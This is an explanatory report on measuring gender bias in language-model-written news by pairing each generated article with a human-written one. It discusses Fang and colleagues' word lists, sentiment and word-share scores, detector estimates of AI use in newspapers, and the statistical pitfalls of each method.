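# Measuring gender bias in AI-generated news by paired comparison with human-written journalism

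## Why researchers compare machine-written news with human-written news

Paired comparison is a method for measuring gender bias in AI-generated news. A researcher takes an article by a journalist, has a language model write another on the same subject, and compares how the two texts write about women and men. *Bias of AI-generated content* (Fang, Che and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of this kind, compared the output of seven models from 2019 to 2023 with 8,629 articles from The New York Times and Reuters.

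A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Given the beginning of an article, it calculates how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the article is complete. Developers often train the model further by having people rate its answers and then adjusting it to produce more of what the raters liked. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and ChatGPT is a familiar example of a model trained this way.

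Fang and colleagues gave most of their models a one-line prompt asking for a news article under a given title, such as "Argentina Wins the 2022 World Cup, Defeating France". A model working from such a prompt alone has no reporting to draw on, so whatever it adds to the headline, including the people it quotes and the adjectives it uses for them, comes from patterns in its training text. If journalists and other writers have habits in how they describe women, the model can pick up those habits and may exaggerate them.

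### What counts as gender bias in news

Fang and colleagues take their general definition of bias from Friedman and Nissenbaum, who in 1996 described biased computer systems as ones that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favor of others. Researchers can check whether discrimination is systematic by counting patterns across thousands of articles. Unfairness is harder to measure, because calling a text unfair to women requires some idea of what a fair text would have looked like and of which kind of unfairness is at issue.

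*Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) selects three definitions of gender bias from earlier research, each targeting a different mechanism. The first is visibility, where an article quotes people of one gender more, treats them as the experts or puts them at the center of events. An example is a story in which all six experts are men and women appear only as local residents. The second is the attribution of stereotypical traits, as when a man delivers a "firm, strategic response" and a woman in the same position responds "emotionally", though the facts don't support the distinction. The third is irrelevant personal focus, meaning attention to looks, family or likeability that a person of another gender in the same role would probably not receive, such as a paragraph about a lawyer's red dress in an article with only one line on the lawyer's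 legal arguments.

Wessel and colleagues chose these definitions so that an article could show one form of bias without the others. To test whether the choice of definition matters, they asked 354 American participants to rate news articles for gender bias from 1 to 6, each using only one of the definitions. On the same set of 300 articles, ratings averaged 2.33 for visibility, 2.02 for stereotypes and 2.03 for irrelevant focus. The gap is small but statistically clear. Four language models did the same task, and the ratings from three of them varied more with the definition than the human ratings did. GPT-4o's largest gap between two definitions was 0.96 points, nearly three times the largest gap in the human ratings. Ratings from the fourth model, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, averaged close to 1 under every definition, with a largest gap of only 0.06 points.

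Participants who rated the same article for gender bias agreed little, even when they used the same definition. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.11, with a margin of error that includes zero. For political bias, it was 0.56. So there is no settled human verdict, at least among untrained readers, on which articles are biased against women. This is part of the appeal of a method that counts words and scores sentences by machine.

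Tone is another form of bias, and most of the paired measurements concern it. The News Literacy Project (2024), an American nonprofit that teaches people to judge news, defines tone as the words and phrases that describe the person, issue or event in a story. Wessel and colleagues cover tone under headings other than gender. They define biased word choice as adjectives, verbs, labels and metaphors that nudge a reader toward liking or disliking someone when a neutral description was available, such as writing that police "crushed a mob" rather than "dispersed the crowd". They define evaluative slant, for political parties and ideologies, as favor or disfavor shown through adjectives and verdict-like conclusions. By extension, a text has a gender-biased tone if its wording presents women less or more favorably than men without a factual reason.

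An article can show one of these forms of bias without the others, so a tool that measures only one can miss the rest. In another of Wessel and colleagues' examples of irrelevant focus, an article describes the warm smile and approachable manner of a senator who introduces a defense bill, but gives only policy credentials for her male colleague. A program that scores tone would probably count the kind words about her in her favor.

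### Coverage bias and presentation bias

Research on the press also divides bias by whether it enters when editors decide what to report or when writers decide how to report it. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) describes this as a division between selection and presentation, but the vocabulary varies. D'Alessio and Allen's review of 59 quantitative studies of presidential elections, which the survey summarizes, used three categories: gatekeeping bias for the choice of stories, coverage bias for the amount of space or airtime each side gets, and statement bias for the attitudes that journalists work into their reports. Fang and colleagues use "coverage bias" more broadly, for bias in which people and events get reported at all, and "presentation bias" for bias in how a text describes them. The rest of this report uses both terms as Fang and colleagues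 do.

A study that prompts a model with a real headline mostly measures presentation bias, because a human editor has already decided that the event is news. Fang and colleagues make this point themselves. They found considerably fewer female words than male words in the average newspaper article, in line with older findings that women receive less media coverage. Because their comparison uses human-written articles as the baseline, a model that reproduced this imbalance exactly would show no bias.

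The distinction between the two is less clear than their definitions suggest. A headline about a hospital merger leaves open whether the article quotes the chief surgeon or the patients, and whether any of them are women, so the model makes those choices. A paired comparison can therefore still measure some of what Wessel and colleagues call visibility, even when the subject of the story is fixed. It can also measure the order in which people appear. Fang and colleagues mention earlier research on human journalism which found that when a man and a woman contribute equally to an event, the report tends to put the man's contribution first.

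### Why a count needs a standard

The simplest way to look for bias in machine-written news would be to count words such as "he" and "father" and words such as "she" and "mother" in all the articles a model has written, then see how far the two totals are from equal. Fang and colleagues note that earlier evaluations of language models used equal shares as the standard.

Researchers object that a raw count of male and female words reflects both an article's subject and the writer's treatment of it. A report on the Argentine men's team winning the World Cup will contain many more male words than female ones because the players are men, and an unbiased writer would produce the same imbalance. Counting more articles won't separate subject from treatment if the subjects themselves lean toward one gender.

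Suppose a model's report on the final contains 18 male words and 2 female words, so that female words make up 10 percent of the gendered total. Suppose female words also make up 10 percent of the gendered total in the model's profile of a company that a man and a woman run together. Both articles fall 40 percentage points short of an even split, so by that measure they look equally biased. But suppose journalists wrote articles under the same two headlines, and female words made up 8 percent of the gendered total in their match report and 50 percent in their company profile. The model's match report is then 2 points above the journalist's and its company profile is 40 points below, so only the profile gives cause for concern.

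Researchers also need human-written news as a baseline for tone, because tone depends partly on the subject of the story. Sentences about a woman in a murder trial report will be grim whoever writes them, and sentences about a woman who has just won a gold medal will be cheerful. A low average sentiment score for sentences about women might mean that the model is harsh toward women, or only that many of that week's stories about women were sad.

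The ideal standard of comparison would be an unbiased text on the same subject. Fang and colleagues concede that such a text may not exist, so they instead use articles from newspapers with a reputation for accuracy, though this substitution is open to doubt.

Pairing removes differences of subject, but it does not remove differences between machine and human prose that are unrelated to gender. There is some evidence of such differences. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024) compared English news written by people with the output of six models and found more fear and disgust, and less joy, in the human texts. A model that writes more positively than journalists about everything will also write more positively about women, so the figure for women has to be compared with the figure for men.

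### How much newspaper text AI already writes

The comparison has practical importance because newspapers print machine-written text, although how much is uncertain. The largest measurement comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between mid-June and mid-September 2025, and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 9.1 percent of the articles. It labeled 5.2 percent of all articles as AI-generated and 3.9 percent as mixed, meaning that some passages looked human-written and others did not.

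AI use varies widely by newspaper size and topic. Pangram flagged 1.7 percent of articles at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller papers. It flagged 16.1 percent of articles on science and technology, 5.2 percent of those on crime and law, and 4.3 percent of those on war. At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal combined, it flagged 4.56 percent of opinion pieces that summer and 0.71 percent of other articles. Newspapers seldom tell readers about this use. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, and found a disclosure in seven.

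In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared articles published before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They used more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024, including opinion pieces from major, local and college newspapers. The share of opinion pieces that appeared to be entirely AI-written rose about tenfold at local papers and 8.6-fold at college papers, but rose less at major outlets.

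False alarms do not seem to explain the 9 percent figure. Russell and colleagues ran the detector Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when almost nobody was writing with AI tools, and it flagged five. At that rate, one would expect fewer than 200 false flags among the 186,507 recent articles, but Pangram flagged about 17,000. Agreement between detectors is less impressive. Another detector, GPTZero, matched Pangram's classification on 88.2 percent of a test set of 1,000 articles, but on only 78.4 percent of the half that Pangram had classified as AI-generated. Russell and colleagues think the two programs probably handle mixed texts differently. Some of the study's authors work for Pangram Labs, which makes the Pangram detector.

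Ansari and colleagues guarded against false alarms differently, by counting an article only if at least two of three detectors flagged it. They also dropped texts under 150 words, on which detectors do badly. Even so, some flagged items in their wider collection turned out to be weather forecasts and subscription notices that older software may have filled in from templates. Their samples of college papers are small, with only 301 opinion pieces for 2024. A tenfold rise is also relative to what the detectors flagged before 2023, which must have been very little and presumably included some errors. I would put more weight on the direction of the change than on its size.

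A more serious limit is that the mixed label doesn't distinguish articles that a model drafted and a reporter rewrote from articles that a reporter drafted and a model corrected for grammar. Russell and colleagues cite a survey in which over half of journalists used AI for editing and about a third used it to generate text. A paired comparison tests something closer to generation, since the model writes the whole article. The 5.2 percent of articles that looked wholly machine-written is therefore the more relevant number, though editors may have contributed substantially to those articles too. As such text spreads, anyone who builds pairs from recent newspapers also has to check that the articles used as human-written examples were written by people.

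### The procedure in outline

The researcher gives a language model the headline, description or subject of a human-written news article, and the model writes its own article. The human-written article, called the reference article, and the generated article form a pair. The researcher then sorts the sentences in both articles using a list of female words and a list of male words. A sentence with more female words than male words counts as female, and one with more male words counts as male. The researcher drops sentences with equal numbers of each, including those with none. Software then scores the sentiment of each remaining sentence from -1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The researcher averages the scores of the female sentences in each article and subtracts the reference article's average from the generated article's. For example, if the female sentences average 0.10 in the reference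 article and 0.04 in the generated article, the signed difference is -0.06, and the absolute difference, which ignores direction, is 0.06. The researcher repeats these steps for the male sentences. To score the model, Fang and colleagues take the larger of the female and male absolute differences from each pair and average them over all the pairs.

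## How each generated article is paired with a human one

### The reference articles, the prompt and the models

Fang and colleagues took their reference articles from two publishers. The New York Times supplied 4,860, dated December 3, 2022 to April 22, 2023: 956 on health, 933 on sports, 903 on the arts, 900 on politics, 458 on US news, 455 on science and 255 on world news. Reuters supplied 3,769, dated April 2 to 22, 2023: 2,145 on business and finance, 496 on sports, 272 on lifestyle, 247 on technology, 143 on world news and 466 from Breakingviews, its financial commentary section.

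A quarter of the collection is Reuters business news from three weeks in one April, and less than 5 percent is world news. An average over all the pairs gives business stories far more weight than a general reader would. The Breakingviews pieces are opinion, so if a model writes a neutral report under one of their headlines, the report will differ in tone from the original regardless of how it treats gender.

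For six of the seven models, the whole prompt was 'Use "[headline]" as a title to write a news article.' The seventh, Grover, was built to write news from a headline, so it received the headline alone. The prompt specified no length, outlet, date or sources. Fang and colleagues also ran a hostile version, which told the model to suppose it was a journalist who believes in androcentrism, a worldview that puts men at the center. ChatGPT refused 89 percent of these requests, and no other model refused any.

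The table lists the models. Parameters are the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The last column gives the number of pairs that Fang and colleagues could use to compare word shares.

| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters | Average article length | Usable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | Rowan Zellers and colleagues | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 575 words | 5,671 |
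| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 774 million | 373 words | 5,150 |
| GPT-3-curie | OpenAI | 2020 | 13 billion | 209 words | 3,316 |
| GPT-3-davinci | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | 254 words | 3,807 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 2022 | 175 billion | 292 words | 3,594 |
| Cohere | Cohere | 2022 | 52.4 billion | 505 words | 5,067 |
| LLaMA-7B | Meta | 2023 | 7 billion | 208 words | 2,818 |

Fang and colleagues drop a pair if either article contains no words from the gender lists, which is more likely when an article is short. The number of usable pairs therefore varies by model. Grover's score covers 66 percent of the headlines and LLaMA-7B's covers 33 percent, and the two sets of headlines may differ in subject. A fairer ranking of the models would use only the headlines for which all seven produced a usable pair.

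### Keeping the reference articles out of the training data

Fang and colleagues chose recent articles so that the models could not have trained on them. A model that had seen a reporter's article in training might reproduce parts of it, which would make the two texts more alike and make the model appear less biased than it is when writing about news it has not seen.

Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues applied the same rule more strictly. They collected 13,371 New York Times articles from October 1, 2023 to January 24, 2024, a period that began after the release of every model they tested. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) reused the articles to study grammar, partly because the models could not have seen them.

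Some larger collections don't have this protection. Roy, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection*, matched about 10,450 New York Times articles with versions by each of six models, including GPT-4o. Their source archive goes back to January 2000, so the models had probably trained on some of the originals. The collection is meant for testing AI-text detectors. Anyone using it to measure gender bias would first have to remove the older articles.

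For the same reason, a repeat of Fang and colleagues' study with current models would need new reference articles. Models released in 2026 have probably trained on text from well after April 2023, which may include the 8,629 articles and later reports on the same events. The study's data is also public on GitHub. Many current models can search the web, so a researcher would have to turn search off to stop them from looking up the original article.

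Newer articles have the opposite problem. AI may have written part of them, as the American figures in the previous section suggest. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) estimates that AI rewrote or revised about 2.5 percent of a sample of news items published in Turkey from 2023 to 2026. A newspaper's ban on AI doesn't guarantee that people wrote all of its articles. Ansari and colleagues cite the State Press, a student paper at Arizona State University, which had to retract stories that violated its "zero-tolerance policy" on AI in published content.

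### What a headline fixes and what it leaves to the model

The model receives only the headline of each reference article, and those articles average 675 words. It therefore doesn't have the same facts as the journalist, although Fang and colleagues say that their design shows how models "present the same facts differently than human journalists".

In their example, the headline gives the winner and loser of the 2022 World Cup final. The reporter also knew that the match ended 3–3 and went to penalties, who scored, and what the players said afterwards. A model whose training text ends before the match has to make up these details. Choosing recent articles to keep the events out of the training data makes this problem worse, because the model hasn't seen the details either.

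A headline fixes the event and often the main person. If it names a famous woman, both the human and the generated article will be about her. If it mentions only "the principal" or "a surgeon", the model has to choose a gender, and a wrong choice can look like bias.

Suppose a thousand headlines each report that an unnamed school principal has resigned, and half of the principals are women. A model with no preference makes the principal a woman half the time, at random. Suppose also that every gendered word in each article refers to the principal. The share of female words then matches exactly in about 500 pairs and differs by 100 percentage points in the rest. The average absolute difference is 50 points, a very high bias score for a model that favors neither gender. The average signed difference is zero, because the errors cancel.

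Invented events affect tone in a similar way. If the real principal left after accusations of bullying and the model invents a fond farewell from the staff, the generated article will score higher on sentiment than the human one. Because that difference comes from the invented events, it is weak evidence of how the model would describe a woman accused of bullying.

Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues gave their models a headline and the first three words of the opening paragraph, then compared the output with the rest of the real paragraph. They acknowledge that this comparison is uneven, because journalists write that paragraph from the full story. They suppose that people who had only the headline would either repeat it or fill the gaps from what they already knew, much as a model does. It would be fairer to compare the models with people writing from the same limited information, but Muñoz-Ortiz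 and colleagues judged this too expensive.

Still, what a model invents can show bias of its own. If a model makes nearly every unnamed surgeon a man, readers will get a distorted picture of surgery. In Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues' data, the journalists used 1.71 male pronouns for every female one, while the four LLaMA models used between 1.86 and 1.89. Mistral 7B was close to the journalists at 1.74, and Falcon 7B was lower at 1.64. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues note that part of the gap may come from "he" used for people in general.

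Newer models may fill in missing details differently. The University of Washington (2026) describes a study of animal characters in 23,800 responses from six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The models made 41 percent of the characters male, 2 percent female, and 57 percent neutral or without any stated gender. Animal stories are very different from news, but if models avoid gendered words in news articles too, many more pairs will drop out of a word-list comparison, and women left out of the text will also be missing from the sentiment scores.

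### Article length and single generations

ChatGPT's articles average 43 percent of the length of the newspaper articles, and LLaMA-7B's average 31 percent. Reporters usually put the main news first and leave background and secondary sources for later, so a 208-word generated article corresponds roughly to the top of a 675-word newspaper article. Comparing it with the whole article mixes differences in length and treatment. Researchers can reduce the length gap by asking the model for a set length or by cutting the newspaper article to match. Short articles also contain few gendered sentences, so their averages vary more by chance, which can inflate the bias score.

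Chance also affects the comparison because Fang and colleagues generated only one article per headline from each model. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce quite different articles. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) used this variation to get two stories on each topic, such as a Macklemore concert cut short by rain. The same prompt was run on a version of GPT-4o until it had produced two articles with distinct headlines and content.

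With only one generated article per headline, an odd result could reflect either the model's usual output or chance. Over thousands of pairs, chance deviations average out in the signed difference but not in the absolute difference, which counts deviations in either direction as bias. Generating five articles per headline would let a researcher measure how much a model's articles vary. If two ChatGPT articles under the same headline differ as much from each other as from the reporter's article, the gap between ChatGPT and the reporter is weak evidence of bias.

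The reference article is also only one version of the story. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared the grammar of 12 New York Times writers and found that they differed more from one another than a writer typically did from a model. The study covered only grammar and not the treatment of women, but it suggests that a second reporter could have written a noticeably different reference article on the same story.

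### Giving the model more to work with

Researchers can reduce invention by putting more into the prompt. The main choices, from least information to most, are:

- A headline. This is cheap and works with any newspaper archive, but the model invents most of the article. Some researchers add a little more. For *DACTYL* (2025), a collection of human and machine texts, they told each model to write as a journalist at one of eight American and British outlets. They also gave it one human-written article to copy for style, along with the title and first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of another.
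- A description. The model gets a summary or abstract of the reference article, as in Roy and colleagues' collection. This usually settles who the main people are and what happened to them, but the model still supplies the quotations and most of the detail.
- The full facts. The model gets the names, events, figures and quotations as notes, without the reporter's sentences. This is closest to the position of a reporter with a full notebook. Someone has to extract the notes first, though, and may carry over the reporter's slant or add their own.
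- The original article. The model rewrites or edits the reporter's text. For *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026), a study of reading effort, researchers gave a model 500 news articles in full, ten by each of 50 authors. The prompt held the information steady and left the wording free. The model completed 496 of the rewrites.

The last two options come closest to measuring how a model describes people when the facts are fixed, but they hide its choices about whom to include. If the reporter quoted six men and the prompt contains all six quotations, a model that would have picked six men by itself looks the same as one that would have picked three women. Another drawback of rewriting is that the prompt includes the reporter's adjectives, which the model may keep.

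The best choice depends on how newsrooms use the model. An editor who types in a headline and publishes the result is using the model much as Fang and colleagues did. A reporter who pastes in notes or a draft gives the model more of the facts, so a headline study may overstate how far the published text would drift from them.

### Trhlik and Stenetorp's corpus

The most developed example of the description method comes from research on political bias. In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) paired 2,100 human-written articles with 56,700 generated ones. The human-written articles came from NEWSROOM, a collection of 1.3 million articles from 38 news sources, released in 2018 with summaries written by journalists and editors. Trhlik and Stenetorp used software to sort the articles by topic and chose 300 each on politics, business, religion, LGBT issues, ecology,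 guns and sports, with sports as a control because it usually has little to do with party politics. They kept articles of 1,000 to 8,000 characters, dropped summaries that were over 500 characters or strayed from the article, and took the longest summaries that remained.

Nine models then wrote articles from the summaries. Six were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2, and the other three were GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A base model has learned only to continue text, and instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests. Each model wrote three articles per summary, one each from a neutral prompt, a prompt for a left-wing article and a prompt for a right-wing article. The neutral part of the corpus therefore contains 18,900 articles, one per model for each reference article.

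Trhlik and Stenetorp requested 250 words in their prompts, and the generated articles average 1,808 characters, or roughly 300 words. They reran the model when an article was under 500 characters, highly repetitive, or full of stray code or foreign characters, and they replaced articles that contained warning messages. These replacements make the articles more comparable, but they remove some of the output a user would have received.

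To measure bias, they had software estimate the probability that an article was right-wing (R) and the probability that it was left-wing (L). They then calculated:

political shift = (R − L for the generated article) − (R − L for the reference article)

The shift is a signed difference. If the reference article scores 0.10 and the generated one scores -0.20, the shift is -0.30, a move to the left.

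On average, the generated articles shifted left. The shift was strongest for GPT-4, followed by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat, and much smaller for the base models. Most instruction-tuned models adopted a slant when asked, but they moved more readily to the left than to the right, and prompts for right-wing news mostly produced centrist articles. Gemma Instruct stayed close to neutral under all three prompts.

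One of the two trained classifiers used for scoring tended to label articles left-wing and the other right-wing, so Trhlik and Stenetorp averaged their scores. They then repeated the test with five language models as judges and got broadly the same result. Subtracting the reference article's score removes a judge's constant bias, but only if the judge treats human and machine prose alike. Llama 2-Chat, for example, tended to label articles right-wing, and its own articles most of all.

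A gender study could borrow much of this design. The summaries would reduce invented details, and the signed shift would show whether women are portrayed more or less favorably. Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model would help show what the later training changes. The slanted prompts would test the measuring tool. If sentiment scores barely differ between an article prompted to flatter women and one prompted to belittle them, the tool is probably missing the bias.

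The corpus would need changes. Its articles date from 2018 or earlier, so most of the nine models may have trained on them. Four of the seven topics (religion, LGBT issues, ecology and guns) were chosen because they provoke political disagreement, so the sample poorly represents everyday news about women. Sports would also be a bad control for gender, since so much sports coverage is about men.

### Newer models

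No published study appears to have repeated Fang and colleagues' design with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is *A Feminist Analysis of Gender Bias* (2025), a master's thesis that paired EuroNews articles about the 2022 World Cup with versions by ChatGPT, Perplexity and DeepAI, and compared them by close reading instead of scores. It found gender bias in both sets, though the AI versions gave more context on how inequality could harm marginalized groups. Because it covers only one tournament and one news outlet, it can't provide a rate of bias for any model.

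Other paired collections use newer models for different purposes. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) draws on 150 news articles, in which human originals are paired with versions by Claude, GPT-4o or o1-pro, but it examines poor writing in general. Nah, Luo and colleagues examined gender in *Algorithmic Bias or Algorithmic Reconstruction?*, but they used GPT-2, which was already in Fang and colleagues' study. The published scores therefore describe models that their developers have since replaced, and an editor can't use them to judge how biased a current model is.

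## Deciding which sentences are about women and which about men

To compare how two articles describe women, a program first has to find the sentences about women. Fang and colleagues do this with two lists of 20 words each. The female list is she, her, hers, herself, woman, women, girl, girls, female, females, mother, mothers, daughter, daughters, sister, sisters, aunt, aunts, niece and nieces. The male list contains the male counterparts. They classify a sentence as female or male according to which list more of its words come from, and exclude sentences with a tie or no listed words.

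Fang and colleagues illustrate the rule with a sentence about a book that examined a novelist's life and uncovered "his harsh treatment of some of the women in his life". The full sentence contains "himself" once and "his" twice, but only one female word, "women", so it counts as male by three words to one.

That label is reasonable, since the novelist is the main subject. But the sentence also describes what he did to women, and its score doesn't count toward the female average. If the sentiment software scores the sentence as negative, the male average falls, just as it would if the writer had insulted a man.

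Small changes in wording can change the label. "Several women endured the novelist's harsh treatment" counts as female because it contains one female word and no male words. "The women endured harsh treatment from him" contains one of each, so the program discards it. Depending on the wording, the same facts can lower the male average, the female average or neither. If the journalist used the original wording and the model used "Several women endured", the model would look harsher toward women even though the two sentences mean much the same.

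The sentiment score for women is therefore the average tone of sentences in which female words outnumber male ones. It mixes how a writer describes women with what women do and what other people do to them. The rule works worst for sentences about men and women interacting, because these often have equal numbers of male and female words or a difference of a single pronoun.

### What the lists miss

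The biggest gap in the word lists is names. The program discards "Maria Lopez won the election" because it contains no listed word, but counts "She won the election" as female. In Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues' data, pronouns of all kinds made up 5.3 percent of the journalists' text and 6.1 to 7.3 percent of the models' text, and the journalists used slightly more proper names. If Fang and colleagues' articles follow the same pattern, the lists catch a larger share of the sentences about people in the generated articles than in the reference articles.

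Fang and colleagues used names to measure racial bias. They ran Google software that finds the people in an article and links them to their Wikipedia pages, then looked up each person's race by hand. This gave them 27,453 names. They could have recorded each person's gender from the same pages.

Fang and colleagues' word lists also lack titles and words for spouses, so a sentence such as "Ms. Lopez thanked the voters" is left out. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, used nearly identical lists to find the words most typical of articles with more female than male words in two large news collections. "Ms" came first in both collections, and "husband" was in the top ten in both. In Fang and colleagues' own topic analysis, "ms" and "husband" were also among the most relevant words of a topic associated with women.

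"Husband" is hard to place because it refers to a man but often appears in text about a woman. *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (2019) lists "wife" as male and "husband" as female for one collection of text. For another, it lists "husband" as female and the capitalized "Husband" as male. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) treats "husband" as masculine. Fang and colleagues' rule classifies "Her husband resigned" as a female sentence, although the man resigned. Adding "husband" to the male list would make it a tie.

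The lists also omit gendered job titles such as "actress", "spokeswoman" and "chairman", and they have no category for non-binary people. The program usually excludes a sentence about a non-binary person, or else classifies it by someone else's gender. For example, it counts "They live with their mother" as female. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that using only two genders is a limitation.

### Larger dictionaries

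One remedy is a longer word list. In *Does Gender Matter in the News?*, Dacon and Liu (2021) compiled large lists of gender-specific and gender-neutral nouns, along with words about careers and family, to study 296,965 short summaries of articles from Microsoft News and HuffPost. They released the lists for other researchers. The word list in *Neuron-Level Interventions* has 139 masculine terms, 127 feminine ones and 112 neutral ones. Counting neutral terms helps researchers tell whether a model has avoided gender or left people out.

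Longer word lists catch many sentences that shorter ones miss, but they can also introduce errors. *Does Gender Matter?* (2019), a study of dialogue systems, uses an earlier list that includes useful pairs such as "chairman" and "chairwoman" or "policemen" and "policewomen". It also pairs "poet" with "poetess", "hosts" with "hostesses" and "millionaire" with "millionairess". Few journalists now write "poetess", so a program using this list would count most mentions of women poets as male. Most of the list's errors would similarly count women as men, because English speakers often use the supposedly male form for everyone.

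Bartl and Leavy (2022), in *Towards Lexical Gender Inference*, point out that handmade lists go out of date and depend on their makers' judgment. They propose finding gendered words automatically, using online databases. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (2024) uses a language model to pick out the words for people in Spanish text. This method counts "personas" (people) and "víctimas" (victims) as feminine because of their grammatical gender, though both can refer to people of any gender. Such words made up 5.8 percent of the words for people it found.

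### Linking pronouns to people

Even a perfect list of gendered words can't connect a name with the pronoun in the next sentence. Coreference resolution software tries to do this by working out which words in a text refer to the same person. For example, an article might say, "Lopez won the election. The former judge thanked her supporters' families. She takes office in May." A word list finds only the second and third sentences, because they contain "her" and "she". Coreference software can link those pronouns to "Lopez", so the first sentence also counts as being about a woman.

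*Fair Play in the Newsroom* (2025) describes a system that finds the people named in an article, links pronouns to them and analyzes the sentiment of every sentence that mentions them. It has categories for non-binary people and for people whose gender is undefined. It counts people separately from mentions, because an article that mentions one man ten times differs from one that mentions ten women once each. *taz2024full* (2025), a study of 1.8 million newspaper articles from 1980 to 2024, used a German version of the system.

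A system that works person by person doesn't have to assign each sentence a single gender. It could count the sentence about the novelist for both him and the women. He and the women would still receive the same score, because the software scores the sentence as a whole and not the writer's attitude to each person in it.

Coreference software also makes mistakes, and these may depend on gender. *WinoPron* (2024) tests for this by giving a system the same sentence with different pronouns. If the system links "he" to the right person but fails with "she", the pronoun probably caused the error. In a study of news, software that links "he" to "the surgeon" more reliably than "she" would miss some of the women surgeons. Steen and Markert avoided the problem by using news articles in which people had already marked the links.

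Guessing gender from names also leaves gaps. In *Gender and Prestige Bias in Coronavirus News Reporting* (2023), name-guessing software could not identify a gender for 36.8 percent of the speakers. The researchers then labeled many of the most frequently mentioned people by hand, but 26.4 percent of the extracted sentences still had no person whose gender could be identified.

Another method is to count the men and women whom journalists quote. Torabi Asr, Mazraeh and colleagues (2021), in *The Gender Gap Tracker*, built software that does this daily for seven Canadian news outlets. *Structural Under-Representation of Women in News* (2026) calculates the female share of quotes in each of about 3.5 million articles from this project. Counting quotes comes closer to measuring whose voices readers hear than counting pronouns does. However, a model given only a headline has to invent most of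 the quotes and often the speakers.

### The word-share measure

Fang and colleagues also use their lists for a simpler measure that needs no sentiment software. For each article, they calculate:

female share = female words ÷ (female words + male words)

They then compare the two articles in a pair:

absolute difference = |female share of the generated article − female share of the reference article|

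They call this the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount that has to move to turn one distribution into another. If the reference article's gendered words are 40 percent female and the generated article's are 20 percent female, 20 percentage points have to move from male to female to make them match. With only two groups, the distance is the difference between the two female shares. A model's score is the average distance over all usable pairs.

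Here is an example with four pairs:

| Pair | Reference article: female and male words | Generated article: female and male words | Female shares | Signed difference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 6 | 1 and 4 | 40% and 20% | −20 points | 20 points |
| B | 2 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 25% and 50% | +25 points | 25 points |
| C | 0 and 6 | 1 and 4 | 0% and 20% | +20 points | 20 points |
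| D | 1 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 25% and undefined | none | none |

Pair D drops out because the generated article has no gendered words. The average absolute difference over the other three pairs is 21.7 points, so the model's score is 0.217. The average signed difference is +8.3 points, so on average the model used a larger share of female words than the journalists did.

Among the seven models, ChatGPT had the lowest score, 0.1536, and GPT-2 had the highest, 0.3201. ChatGPT's female share therefore differed from the journalist's by an average of 15.36 percentage points. The scores measure only the size of the difference, so they don't show whether a model's female share was higher or lower than the journalist's.

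Software for testing language models still uses similar word counts. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package, counts words for each group and compares the result with a standard the user chooses, such as equal shares.

### Did the models use fewer female words?

To find the direction of the bias, Fang and colleagues counted how often a model used a smaller share of female words than the journalist. The rate ranges from 56.04 percent for GPT-3-curie to 73.89 percent for Grover, and they conclude that all seven models show noticeable bias against women. That would follow if an unbiased model scored 50 percent, but because of how they select the pairs, an unbiased model would probably score higher.

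The comparison includes a pair only if the reference article contains at least one female word. For ChatGPT, this keeps 2,045 of 3,594 pairs. In the other 1,549, the journalist's female share is zero, so ChatGPT's could only be equal or higher. Excluding these pairs removes many possible increases. It doesn't remove possible decreases in the same way, because the comparison still includes reference articles in which every gendered word is female, where the share can only stay the same or fall.

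A model that used female words exactly as often as the journalists did, but scattered them over the stories at random, would, like the journalists, use none in about 43 percent of its articles. Among the pairs whose reference article contains female words, the generated article would therefore have none in 43 percent, making its share lower. In the other 57 percent, both articles would have some, and the generated share would be lower about half the time if exact ties are rare. The female-lower share would then be about 71.5 percent, even though the model has no preference for either gender.

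Real models follow the headline, so chance alone would usually give them a figure below 71.5 percent. We can't tell from the published averages how much lower it would be. Still, 50 percent is the wrong baseline, and six of the seven results are below 71.5 percent.

Fang and colleagues' figures are detailed enough to put the missing pairs back. ChatGPT's female share was lower than the journalist's in 1,158 pairs, which is 32.2 percent of all 3,594. In the remaining two-thirds, it was equal or higher. If the same pairs underlie all the published figures, the average signed difference also follows from them:

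average signed difference = average absolute difference − 2 × (pairs with a lower share × their average decrease) ÷ all pairs

For ChatGPT, this is 15.36 − 2 × (1,158 × 24.50) ÷ 3,594, or −0.4 points. The last two columns of the table give the same calculations for every model.

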